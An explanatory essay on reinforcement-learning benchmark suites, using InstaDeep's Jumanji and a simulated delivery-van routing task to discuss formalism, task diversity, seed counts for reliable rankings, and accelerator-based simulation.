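# Why reinforcement learning needs benchmark suites, and how far one suite can represent industrial problems

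## What a reinforcement-learning benchmark suite is and what its scores are used to claim

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent acts on some system, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers compare reinforcement-learning algorithms on benchmark suites, which are collections of simulated tasks with a shared interface and shared scoring rules. They use the scores to argue that one algorithm is better than another, and sometimes also that the field is getting closer to generally capable agents or to agents that industry can use, though the scores support some of these claims much better than others.

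### A delivery van as a decision problem

Operations researchers study the capacitated vehicle routing problem, in which a van must supply a set of customers from one depot by the shortest route but cannot carry everything at once. The AI company InstaDeep publishes a simulated version, with rules set out in its *Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem (CVRP) Environment*. The standard version has 20 customers at random points in a square with sides of length 1. Each customer wants between 1 and 10 units of goods, and the van holds 30. Orders total about 110 units on average, so the van usually has to return to the depot for more at least three times.

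Before each move the agent receives an observation of where the customers are, what each one wants, who is still waiting, where the van is and how much it has left. The action is the number of the next stop, with 0 for the depot. The reward is the negative of the distance to that stop, and for the last customer the distance includes the trip back to the depot. An impossible choice, such as a customer who already has the goods, brings a penalty of 2 × 20 × √2, or about 57. No legal round can be longer than that, because it needs at most 40 legs, out and back to each customer, and no leg is longer than the square's diagonal, √2.

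An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. A dispatcher could write one by hand, such as "drive to the nearest customer whose order can be filled from what is left in the van, and if there is none, return to the depot." Industry already uses hand-written policies like this, called rule-based controllers, and they are the natural baseline for a learned policy.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one complete delivery round. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose there are only two customers, A at distance 0.3 from the depot and B at distance 0.5, with 0.4 between them. The round is 1.2 long in either direction, so without discounting both orders have the same return. With γ = 0.8, and the drive back to the depot included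 in the second reward, visiting A first gives −0.3 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −1.02, while visiting B first gives −0.5 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −1.06. The discounted return therefore favours A first, even though the van drives the same distance. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the optimal policy depends on γ, yet researchers usually report undiscounted sums, so they train agents on one objective and evaluate them on another.

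The mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023) writes as the tuple M = (S, A, μ, P, R, γ).

| Symbol | Name | In the delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| S | state space | every possible combination of customer locations, orders, customers still waiting, van position and remaining load |
| A | action space | the numbers 0 to 20, one for each possible next stop |
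| μ | initial state distribution | the random draw of locations and orders at the start of a round |
| P | transition function | what changes after a move: the customer now has the goods, and the load is smaller |
| R | reward function | minus the distance driven |
| γ | discount factor | how much a later leg counts compared with an earlier one |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the van got there. The aim is to find a policy π with the highest expected return, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], averaged over the random draws in the task and in the policy. In the van task the observation contains everything that matters for the next decision, but often an observation leaves some of this out. A factory controller, for example, may have readings from a few sensors and no direct knowledge of the rest of the plant. Such a task is modelled as a partially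 observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and a function giving the probability of each.

### Environments, tasks and benchmarks

The words "environment" and "task" cause confusion because papers use them differently. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, split the tuple in two. The environment consists of the possible states (S), the available actions (A) and what each action leads to (P). A task adds the reward, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the rule for when an episode ends. One environment can therefore have many tasks. For example, the same van and customers give one task if the reward is minus the distance, and another if it is minus the number of late deliveries. An instance is one concrete problem within a task, such as a particular set of 20 addresses and orders. Brockman, Cheung and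 colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, instead call their tasks "environments", and so do Bonnet and colleagues.

An agent is also different from an algorithm. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) borrow an analogy from animal research, in which the agent is a single rat in a maze and the algorithm, with all its settings fixed, is the subspecies. Two training runs of the same algorithm with different seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a run) produce two agents, and one may do far better than the other. Researchers who use a benchmark want to learn about the algorithm.

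*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) defines a benchmark as a software library or dataset that comes with community guidelines for its standard use and predefined metrics for ranking algorithms. The paper contrasts this with an engineer's simulator. An engineer who needs a control policy for one robot simulates that robot, checks how far the simulation departs from the machine, tunes an algorithm until the policy works, and then installs it. A researcher using a benchmark has little interest in the policy itself, since hardly anyone needs a program that plays Atari games. The researcher wants to know whether the method that produced the policy would produce good policies elsewhere.

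Voelcker and colleagues' core requirement is therefore that an algorithm which does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives. Benchmarks can fail even this modest requirement. When they ran the same algorithms on two standard versions of a one-legged hopping robot, two algorithms that did well on one version earned no reward on the other.

### From Atari games to simulated offices

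The best-known early suite is made up of video games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) gave researchers a single interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600 console. They wanted tasks varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and made by outsiders with no stake in the results. They tuned their learning methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, and no method did well on all of them. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) still describes the suite as a platform for evaluating general competency in AI. In 2016, OpenAI Gym put Atari games, simulated robots, a board game and small textbook problems behind one interface, with public scoreboards and version numbers to keep results comparable. It had no hidden test set, so Brockman and colleagues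 asked users to publish write-ups and code that would let others judge whether an algorithm was merely tailored to the tasks. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents Gym's maintained successor.

Developers then began moving the simulations onto graphics cards and other accelerators, with CuLE for Atari games, Isaac Gym for robots, and Brax and Gymnax in the numerical library JAX. More recently, the word "environment" has spread to language models. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe imitation spreadsheets, websites and code repositories in which a model works on a written instruction and a grader, usually automatic, scores the attempt. AI companies want these mostly for training. An employee at one supplier guessed that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. Hugging Face's public catalogue, *Environments*, includes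 terminal tasks and simulated calendar and messenger apps.

### Jumanji and its three demands

Jumanji is a useful example because its makers aimed at industrial problems and were frank about how far they got. Bonnet and colleagues complain that most open-source libraries have little connection with practical problems. The version of the suite they describe has 22 tasks, of which eleven concern routing, five packing and six logic. The routing group contains the delivery van, the travelling salesman and a robot warehouse, but also Snake and PacMan. The packing group covers container loading, the scheduling of jobs on machines and Tetris, and the logic group includes Sudoku, Minesweeper and graph colouring. The core tasks are NP-hard combinatorial problems, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance both exactly and quickly. The page for the current release, InstaDeep's *Jumanji*,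 lists 24 tasks, having added a foraging task and a search-and-rescue task, although its text gives the number as 22.

Bonnet and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning will become useful in the real world only with benchmarks that are fast, flexible and scalable. A fast benchmark runs its simulation on accelerators, so researchers can try ideas more quickly. A flexible benchmark lets users alter a task to add realistic features, such as randomness or a shift in the kind of cases that arise. In Jumanji, users do this largely through instance generators, the programs that produce the problem instances. A scalable benchmark lets users set the difficulty, for example by adding cities to a tour.

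This list overlaps only partly with the more common wish for suites that are diverse, fast and extensible. Diversity appears in Jumanji's subtitle but not among the three demands. It is a property of the whole suite, whereas flexibility and scalability are properties of single tasks. A delivery round with 200 customers in clusters is harder than one with 20 customers scattered at random, and perhaps more realistic, but it does not add a new kind of problem. Extensibility is the ability to add a new problem to the suite, such as the control of a cooling plant. Flexibility helps in part, since users can supply their own starting states and reward functions, but a cooling plant needs new states, actions and dynamics. Bonnet and colleagues provide a template for writing such environments, and they call the ability to do so crucial because no suite can handle all situations.

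They return to this in their conclusion, writing that it is hard to capture the full complexity of industrial situations in one benchmark and adding, "Nor can a single benchmark cover the full range of possible industry situations." These limits are separate, since a suite could have a task for every industry and still get the details of each wrong, or model one plant perfectly and leave out all the others. One narrower gap is that every task in the version they describe has discrete actions, which suit choosing a next stop but not setting a valve.

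### Four steps from a score to a claim about industry

A number from such a suite turns into a claim about industry in four steps, which researchers seldom write out:

1. *A score.* Agents trained with algorithm A complete the simulated delivery round with a certain average route length.
2. *A ranking.* Algorithm A is better than algorithm B.
3. *General capability.* Algorithm A is good at learning to solve decision problems, including problems outside the suite.
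4. *Usefulness in industry.* A firm that adopted algorithm A would do better than it does with its present methods.

A score is only meaningful if everyone runs the same task, and runs it often enough. The first condition can fail even when everyone uses the same game. In Atari games with several lives, researchers can end an episode when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. Castro found that this choice can have a large effect on the result, and that two popular software libraries default to one option and two to the other. Bonnet and colleagues trained their baseline agents with three seeds per task, and Patterson and colleagues list averaging over three or five runs among the common errors of the field. Three seeds are enough for a first look at whether a task is learnable, but not for a claim that one algorithm beats another by a few per cent.

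A fair ranking also requires that both algorithms receive comparable tuning and the same amount of experience. Patterson and colleagues re-examined a well-known comparison on a simulated running robot, in which the algorithm SAC had outperformed the older DDPG. They used 30 runs instead of the original 5 and tuned DDPG properly. When neither algorithm began with a phase of random exploration, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Even a fair ranking holds only for the tasks used to produce it. Castro compared the algorithms DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games and found that their order could change with the subset.

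The claim of general capability requires that the tasks represent some wider class of problems, and somebody has to say which class. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes up the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that the same observations fit rival generalisations equally well. Good results on the van task fit both "good at routing" and "good at problems with 20 random points in a square". Only the first description implies good results on a real street map, but more instances from the same generator cannot show which is right because the two agree on all of them. Existing suites also sample a narrow range of tasks. *Building2Building* (2026) observes that most benchmarks for generalisation in reinforcement learning consist of video games or robotics tasks, and that it is unclear whether improvements carry over to other domains.

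Bonnet and colleagues ran one learning algorithm on all 22 tasks, but they designed the neural networks to suit each task and trained separate agents. High scores on every task would have shown that the algorithm is general in the sense that people who know how to fit a network to a problem can adapt it to different tasks, but not that any single agent can do all 22.

Usefulness in industry depends on whether the target problem can be faithfully formulated as a task, and on whether the learned policy beats the rule-based controller under working conditions. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, say that current benchmarks tend to be idealised, fully observable and stationary, meaning that the rules of the system do not change over time. Real plants rarely meet these conditions. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026)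 draws on a deployment in a research factory and traces many of the difficulties to how the problem is formulated: which actions to allow, how to weigh the parts of the reward, and what to do about missing information. A benchmark comes with these choices already made, so a high rank is no evidence that researchers can make them well. Castro adds that most if not all successful applications have needed a team of reinforcement-learning experts, which makes it hard to say how much of the success is due to the algorithm.

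Good evidence for each step in an argument is not enough if the steps do not connect. Reynolds starts from a principle of educational testing, associated with Michael Kane, that validity belongs to a particular use of a score and not to the test itself. He then shows that two well-supported inferences need not form a supported chain. Suppose that one study finds algorithm A in first place on the simulated van task, and another finds that a haulage firm saved fuel with a learned dispatcher. Both may be right, but if the firm's system used a different network and real road distances, and a human dispatcher corrected its routes, the second study's evidence does not depend on the benchmark. Linking the two would require evidence that a better rank on simulated rounds goes with lower fuel use on real ones.

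## Why a suite needs tasks that differ in structure

An algorithm's rank can change from task to task because learning methods depend on features that only some tasks have. The simulated delivery round is easy in this respect. The agent receives a penalty right after each leg, so it soon learns which legs have large penalties, and it can decide without remembering anything. If the agent instead learned only the total distance at the end of the round, a method that learns mainly from the next reward would have little information to learn from. A method that plays out whole rounds and compares their totals would hardly be affected. If the observation left out the remaining load, an agent without memory would have to guess whether the van could fill the next order.

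Researchers often explain this need by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) paraphrases as the claim that no optimisation algorithm is the best on every problem. The theorem is of limited help in designing a suite because it covers all conceivable problems, including many that nobody will ever meet. There is good evidence that algorithm rankings change even between tasks that researchers regard as nearly the same, and this matters more to a suite's design.

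### Two versions of one hopping robot

The one-legged robot that Voelcker and colleagues used, the Hopper, has to hop forward without falling over. One version is in Gym and the other is in the DeepMind Control Suite, a larger collection of simulated bodies. Both run on the MuJoCo physics simulator, but they differ in three ways.

| | Gym | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | three | four, because the torso has an extra link |
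| Reward at each step | a bonus for staying roughly upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, minus a small cost for large torques | a number between 0 and 1, which is 0 when the robot has toppled over |
| After a fall | the episode ends | the episode runs on to 1,000 steps |

The last two differences reinforce each other. When a Gym Hopper falls, it immediately restarts upright and earns its bonus again. A DeepMind Control Hopper that falls after 20 steps can spend the other 980 on the ground, where it earns nothing and produces data only about lying there. Agents fall constantly early in training, so they receive much less reward in the DeepMind Control version.

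Voelcker and colleagues chose four algorithms that represent different approaches. SAC learns only from what happens in the simulation. MBPO also trains neural networks to predict the robot's next state and reward, and passes these predictions to SAC as extra training data. ALM learns a compressed description of the state and makes its predictions in that form. DIAYN ignores the task's reward. To learn a set of distinct skills, it rewards the agent when a second network, the discriminator, can identify from the robot's state which skill is running. The developers of all four had published their results on the Gym version.

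The team ran the three reward-based algorithms with 30 seeds and the same settings on both versions. On Gym, SAC solved the task, and MBPO and ALM did as well or better. On DeepMind Control, SAC did poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward at all. With 30 seeds, bad luck is unlikely to explain this, and neither MBPO nor ALM succeeded after moderate tuning. Somebody who had tested only on Gym would therefore have recommended MBPO and ALM, which learn a predictive model, over SAC, and testing only on DeepMind Control would have reversed that recommendation.

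DIAYN failed in a different way. In the original experiments, the Gym Hopper learned a variety of movements. On DeepMind Control, the robot moved into a position within the first 50 to 100 steps and, for almost every skill, stayed there. The discriminator could easily distinguish these static poses, and DIAYN's objective only requires skills to be distinguishable. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that early termination, a seemingly incidental detail of the Gym task, is part of what makes DIAYN work as intended.

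Early termination is an obvious possible cause of the other failures too, so the study ran the Gym version again without it. MBPO performed poorly, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before. Early termination alone therefore cannot explain why ALM fails on DeepMind Control. The cause may be the extra joint, the different reward or some combination, but the study did not vary these separately.

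The results do not count against every method that learns a predictive model. Voelcker and colleagues point to TD-MPC2, which learns such a model and has strong published results on the DeepMind Control version. They did not run it themselves, because adapting it to Gym might have required substantial changes to the code. Its results are strong only in relative terms, since they put the best recent scores on this task, including TD-MPC2's, at roughly 500 points out of a possible 1,000.

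Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and fifteen DeepMind Control tasks, with six seeds per task. MBPO matched or beat SAC on every Gym task. With the same settings, it never improved on random behaviour on six of the DeepMind Control tasks, although SAC did learn on those six. MBPO without its predicted data is SAC, so the predicted data must cause these failures. The prediction error settled below 25 per cent of the size of the true values in all six Gym tasks, but above 100 per cent in the DeepMind Control hopper tasks, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil knew of only two studies that reported results for it on DeepMind Control.

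They tried several modern remedies, found that none closed the gap consistently, and concluded that it was fundamental. But the weakness was largely repairable. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) finds that MBPO's predictions about actions the agent did not take can be unreliable even when its one-step error looks low. A repaired version beats SAC on all but two of the DeepMind Control tasks in the comparison, both hopper tasks. MBPO appeared in 2019, but for years its usual test tasks gave researchers no reason to look for the weakness.

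### Different looks and different structure

Adding tasks to a suite does not necessarily make it a better test. *Building2Building* lists RLBench, with 100 tasks, and Meta-World, with 50, among the main benchmarks for generalisation, and both consist entirely of tasks for robot arms. Whether the task is opening a drawer or pressing a button, a single agent sends continuous motor commands to one arm, so an algorithm that copes with one task may well cope with the other for the same reasons. Fifty such tasks test manipulation well, but they are poor evidence of how an algorithm would perform on other kinds of problem.

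Conversely, a change that would not show in a picture can produce a different kind of problem. The table below changes one property of the delivery round at a time.

| Property | The delivery round as it stands | A changed version | What the algorithm then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | the agent sees all orders and the remaining load | the agent learns the size of an order only on arrival | memory, and estimates of what it cannot see |
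| Delay of reward | a cost after every leg | one cost at the end of the round | a way to work out which legs were to blame |
| Action type | the number of the next stop | the next stop and a driving speed | a policy that can output any number in a range |
| Number of agents | one van | several vans, each with its own agent | a way to cope with others who change their behaviour as they learn |
| Randomness | no chance events once the round has begun | travel times that vary with the traffic | plans that still work when a leg takes longer than expected |

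Some of these changes make an algorithm unusable. DQN, the algorithm behind the early Atari successes, estimates a value for each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. That works for 21 possible stops, but, as Luo and colleagues note, nobody can list every value of a continuous action, so such tasks need methods that output the action directly. Other changes only make learning slower or less reliable, and these effects are harder to predict without running the experiment. Suites such as Gym4ReaL deliberately include several of these difficulties.

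The five properties are a better guide than appearances to how tasks differ, but the Hopper shows that they do not fully predict how algorithms will rank. Both versions have continuous actions, a single agent and an essentially full view of the robot's body. They differ in little besides how often reward arrives, yet the ranking of the algorithms reversed. Voelcker and colleagues want researchers to stop relying on intuitive groups such as "legged robots" until somebody has tested whether the grouping helps predict how algorithms perform. They would prefer quantities that researchers can compute for any task, such as the effective horizon, a measure of how difficult exploration is, which other researchers have applied to Atari games.

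### Testing one ability at a time

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents bsuite, a collection of small experiments designed around such properties. Each experiment targets one difficulty and leaves out as much else as possible. Most of the suite's value comes from the experiments' adjustable size, which lets a researcher run an algorithm on a range of sizes and see where it stops working.

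The memory length experiment tests how long an agent can remember a single bit. At the first step, the agent sees either +1 or −1. It then sees nothing informative until step N, when it must choose between +1 and −1. It is rewarded if its choice matches what it saw at the first step and penalized if not. Osband and colleagues ran three algorithms with N between 1 and 100, for 10,000 episodes each. DQN and a variant called Bootstrapped DQN learned nothing for any N above 1 because their networks had no memory. A2C, which had a recurrent network, did well up to N = 30 but no better than chance beyond that, because the training procedure passed learning signals back through only 30 steps.

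Deep sea tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. An agent that goes right at every step receives a reward of 1 at the end, or 0.99 after penalties. Every other route returns zero or slightly less, so the penalties discourage the very moves that lead to the reward. An agent that moves at random reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. For N = 10 that is about one episode in 1,000, so 10,000 episodes contain around ten successes. For N = 20 it is about one in a million, and the chance of any success in 10,000 episodes is roughly 1 per cent. The action that means "right" also varies randomly from cell to cell, so an agent cannot reach the reward by repeating one action. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration,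 coped with large grids.

Bootstrapped DQN fails the memory test and passes the exploration test, while A2C does the reverse. Which algorithm is better depends on what the target problem requires.

A broad game suite cannot easily give this kind of diagnosis, because each game requires several abilities together. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents a single large survival game that requires exploration, long-term planning and memory at once. The player descends through nine randomly generated floors with 19 kinds of creature. Potions change their effects in every episode, so the agent has to try them and remember the results. Five methods, some specialised in exploration, made little progress in a billion steps each. A low total score in this game shows that the agent lacks an ability, but not which one. Osband and colleagues suggest using bsuite to find out. For example,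 if an agent cannot connect an action with a reward more than 20 steps later, that may be what limits it in the large game, in which case better exploration will not help.

Because each small experiment isolates one ability, the experiments show little about how abilities combine. An agent can remember one bit for 30 steps and still be unable to remember the layout of a building while planning a route through it. The designers also have to know in advance which abilities matter, whereas Atari games can expose difficulties nobody thought to test. The 2019 release contained no experiment on hierarchical learning, in which an agent breaks a long job into sub-goals, and Osband and colleagues do not claim to cover even most of the important issues. Another weakness is that Osband was also the first author of the paper that introduced Bootstrapped DQN, which performed best on deep sea. This does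 not invalidate the experiment, since anyone can check its logic, but it falls far short of the Atari ideal of tasks made by people with no stake in the results.

### What Jumanji's tasks vary and what they hold fixed

By these standards, the 22 Jumanji tasks that Bonnet and colleagues describe are varied in some respects and uniform in others. The delay of reward varies a lot. The delivery task gives a reward after every leg, while the Rubik's Cube task gives 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. This difference shows up in their experiments, where they trained on a partly scrambled cube and very easy Sudokus, which have the same all-or-nothing reward, for the main comparison. When they made the cube harder, performance fell sharply, and in the hardest setting the agent learned nothing. Observability also varies, since Minesweeper hides the mines. Randomness varies too, since the sliding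 game 2048 adds a new tile at random after each move, whereas a delivery round involves no randomness once it has begun.

The tasks do not differ in action type, since every action is discrete, and the baselines do not differ in the number of agents. Five tasks, including the robot warehouse and a delivery problem with several vans, involve several vehicles, robots or wires that move at the same time. For these, Bonnet and colleagues train a single agent that receives the whole observation and issues every command at each step. They explain that they only wanted reasonable baselines, and a user could instead treat each robot as a separate agent. But the baseline results do not measure how well robots coordinate when each sees only part of the warehouse.

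Using a separate network for each task also limits what the scores mean, because the designers put knowledge about the problem into these networks. Tasks on a grid mostly use convolutional networks, the standard choice for images, and tasks about sets of objects mostly use transformers. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, it makes no difference how the cities are numbered. Twenty cities can be numbered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, far too many for an agent to learn separately that they all describe the same problem, so Bonnet and colleagues chose a network in which renumbering the cities only renumbers the outputs. Their Sudoku network treats the digits in a similar way, because swapping all the 3s and 6s in a puzzle leaves its difficulty unchanged. They saw no obvious way to do this for the Rubik's Cube, so they feed the cube in as a plain list of numbers and say that a network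 that respected its symmetries would probably do better.

A poor score on the cube may therefore reflect the network as much as the algorithm. Researchers can still compare two learning algorithms fairly by giving both the same 22 networks. Testing one general agent would require a single network that accepts grids, graphs and sets. Jumanji's arrangement is arguably closer to industrial practice, where engineers can adapt a network to their plant. But this adaptation is part of the work of using reinforcement learning, and no benchmark score includes the hours it takes.

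### One set of settings for many suites

A stricter test allows separate training on each task but forbids changing the algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Castro writes that an algorithm's performance often depends more on these settings than on its mathematical properties. In one of his examples, researchers reported that a new method, SimPLe, had beaten Rainbow on a version of the Atari benchmark that limits training data, but others then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. In another, DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced the routine that updates its network weights.

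*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the stricter test to a new algorithm, MR.Q, on 118 environments from four benchmarks: Gym, Atari and two forms of DeepMind Control that differ in what the agent observes. With a single set of hyperparameters, MR.Q came first on both forms of DeepMind Control. On Gym it finished slightly behind TD7, which is known to do well there. On Atari it beat DQN, Rainbow and PPO but lost to DreamerV3, which has 40 times as many parameters and did comparatively badly on the other benchmarks. MR.Q performed best overall, though its margin depends on how one averages over tasks. No algorithm came first on every benchmark, even though all four consist of games and simulated bodies.

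*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) shows the limits of fixed settings more clearly. It looks for better default values for existing algorithms by taking the best 10 per cent of runs in each training environment and deriving one typical value for each hyperparameter from them. It then checks these values on 25 environments that were not used to choose them. For every algorithm, the new defaults fell within the ranges associated with strong performance more often than the alternatives did, including the defaults supplied by software libraries. They still could not match a search on the target environment, because environments differ both in which hyperparameters matter most and in their best values. A firm with one plant can do that search if it has a good simulator. If it has to experiment on the plant, each trial takes time and money, and an algorithm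 that works acceptably with its default settings may be more useful to the firm than one that performs best after long tuning.

### How the field's environments are distributed

MR.Q's 118 environments are typical of what researchers test on, but papers that introduce new environments now have a different emphasis. Luo and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 papers on reinforcement-learning environments. Excluding work with language models, the share for robotics fell from 30.4 per cent in 2015–2019 to 15.9 per cent since 2020, and the share for games fell from 12.6 to 3.0 per cent. The category "optimisation, systems and operations" now accounts for 48.6 per cent, which at first sight suggests that industrial problems have become the main focus.

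Their counting method makes this less certain. They counted papers, so a suite of 100 tasks counts as much as a single simulator. They kept only papers with enough citations, at least 80 for the oldest and 8 for the newest, and then filtered titles and abstracts for signs that the paper presented a simulator, benchmark, dataset or "problem". The term "problem" could admit papers that apply reinforcement learning to one scheduling or network problem without releasing anything for others to use, which may inflate the share of optimisation. The team labelled about 200 papers by hand, used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label the other 1,983, and inspected a 5 per cent sample. The 3.0 per cent for games also doesn't measure how many researchers still run their experiments on the old Atari games.

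These shares describe application domains, which are a poor guide to structure. Delivery routes and power grids both belong to optimisation and operations, but a delivery task may offer a short list of choices and complete information, while a grid controller may have to set continuous quantities from incomplete readings. Luo and colleagues labelled their papers for observability, action space, reward and number of agents, but they discuss these properties mostly through examples. They have published the labels, so readers can count how many environments hide part of the state or involve more than one agent.

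## Why speed matters and what parallel simulation leaves out

Runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can produce very different results. Each agent learns from data its own behaviour produces, so small early differences can grow. Researchers therefore have to repeat their runs, and a fast simulator makes this practical. They usually get the speed by running thousands of copies of the simulator at once, but a firm cannot run thousands of copies of its plant.

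### How many runs a reliable ranking needs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how many runs it takes to compare algorithms reliably. They used eight standard algorithms and 14 small environments, with tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and crossing a grid. They ran each of the 112 combinations of algorithm and environment about 334,000 times, more than 37 million runs in total, and treated the results as the true performance of each algorithm.

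They then imitated what researchers normally do. They drew between 10 and 1,000 runs per combination from the stored results and calculated an overall score for each algorithm. They calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the scores using the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the observed runs to see how much the score varies. They did this 1,000 times for each sample size and counted how often the intervals missed the true scores, which should happen at most 5 per cent of the time.

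When every environment had equal weight, the intervals met this standard only above about 100 seeds per combination according to the main text, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 50. Highly cited papers had used one, three or five seeds. A likely reason is that a handful of runs often includes none of the rare, very bad ones, and the bootstrap cannot produce outcomes missing from its sample.

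Even reliable intervals can be too wide to rank algorithms. At 100 seeds, their average width was 0.15, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Jordan and colleagues also tried a stricter weighting that prevents an algorithm from coming first just because the weights suit it. Identifying the best algorithm could then take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm was better everywhere.

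They estimate that scaling up the well-known experiments to get reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation. They conclude that benchmarks should not be the only evidence that an algorithmic idea works, and want researchers to add small controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 empirical papers from a leading machine-learning conference, 91 per cent compared methods on benchmarks and 35 per cent included such an experiment.

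One hundred seeds is not a universal threshold, since the number depends on how much runs vary and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the true difference, each algorithm needs about

n = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / Δ²

runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about training language models with reinforcement learning, measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. A 5-point difference then takes 16 seeds per algorithm, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference 99.

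The number of seeds needed also depends on the measure. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared an agent with memory and one without in a small grid world where the agent sees only nearby cells. The 60 runs took about 6.5 hours on a laptop. About ten seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate, provided both agents used the same seeds. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would need about a hundred seeds, because 76 per cent of the variation in that verdict came from chance during evaluation.

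The agent with memory won by 25 points, but most of that lead seems to have come from its ability to count steps. Episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, so it was useful to know how much time had passed, and only the agent with memory could keep track. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the step number to a memoryless agent of the same size, it came within 3.3 points. More seeds would have made the original gap more certain without revealing its cause. Jordan and colleagues think the main limitation of benchmarks, more important than cost, is that they show which algorithm did better but not why.

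### The hours for a five-task suite

Bonnet and colleagues list training times for Jumanji's tasks on an eight-core TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. The table below compares two algorithms on five of the tasks closest to industry and treats each listed time as the length of one run.

| Task | One run | Two algorithms, 5 seeds each | Two algorithms, 100 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | 20 minutes | 3 hours | 67 hours |
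| Travelling salesman | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 500 hours |
| Delivery round | 3 hours | 30 hours | 600 hours |
| Robot warehouse | 6.5 hours | 65 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Container packing | 30 hours | 300 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Total | 42 hours | 423 hours | 8,467 hours |

On one machine, the comparison takes about 18 days with 5 seeds and 353 days with 100. Comparing eight algorithms with 100 seeds would take almost four years. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation, and tuning the algorithms would add to it.

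Container packing accounts for 71 per cent of the total. Without it, the 100-seed comparison would take 103 days, so a team with a limited budget has a strong reason to drop the slowest task, however important it is to industry. These times are also for fast hardware. Bonnet and colleagues report that full training on an ordinary processor takes weeks for Connector, a task in which the agent lays wires between pairs of points on a grid.

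### How a simulator runs on an accelerator

In a conventional set-up, the simulator runs on the computer's main processor, the CPU, and the neural network runs on a graphics processor, or GPU. At every step the observation goes to the GPU and the chosen action comes back, and each processor spends time waiting for the other. Jumanji avoids this as follows:

1. *Explicit state.* The delivery simulator does not remember where the van is between calls. The calling program passes in the complete state, including the key for future random draws, together with an action. It gets back the new state, the observation and the reward.
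2. *No side effects.* The function that advances the simulation changes nothing outside itself, and the same inputs always give the same outputs. Many copies can therefore run at once without interfering with each other.
3. *Compilation.* JAX translates the function into a program for the accelerator. The first call is slow because it includes the translation, but later calls are fast.
4. *Many copies.* JAX turns the function for one van into a function for thousands of vans, each on its own round. The chip applies the same instruction to all of them at once.
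5. *One chip for everything.* The choice of action, the simulation and the updates to the network become a single program, so data no longer has to move between processors at every step.
6. *Several chips.* Each chip simulates its own share of the copies, and the chips average their updates to the network.

Bonnet and colleagues tested the fifth step on Connector, running 2,048 copies of it. They moved the learning from the CPU to a GPU first, then the choice of action, and finally the simulation. Most of the speedup came from moving the simulation.

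Matthews and colleagues rewrote an existing survival game, Crafter, in this way. On the same machine, the original ran at no more than 1,580 steps per second and the rewrite at 405,618, measured over the whole of training. At those speeds, a billion steps would take about a week in the original and 41 minutes in the rewrite. Farr (2026) reports in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* that a run of 996 million steps on the rewritten game took about 16 minutes on one GPU of a different model, or 4.6 minutes on eight.

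At 16 minutes per run, 100 seeds take about 27 hours on one GPU, so the number of runs that Jordan and colleagues ask for is now practical on tasks like this. With eight GPUs, it is faster to give each GPU its own seeds than to use all eight on one run at a time, because separate runs never have to wait for each other. The first approach takes about three and a half hours, and the second takes nearly eight.

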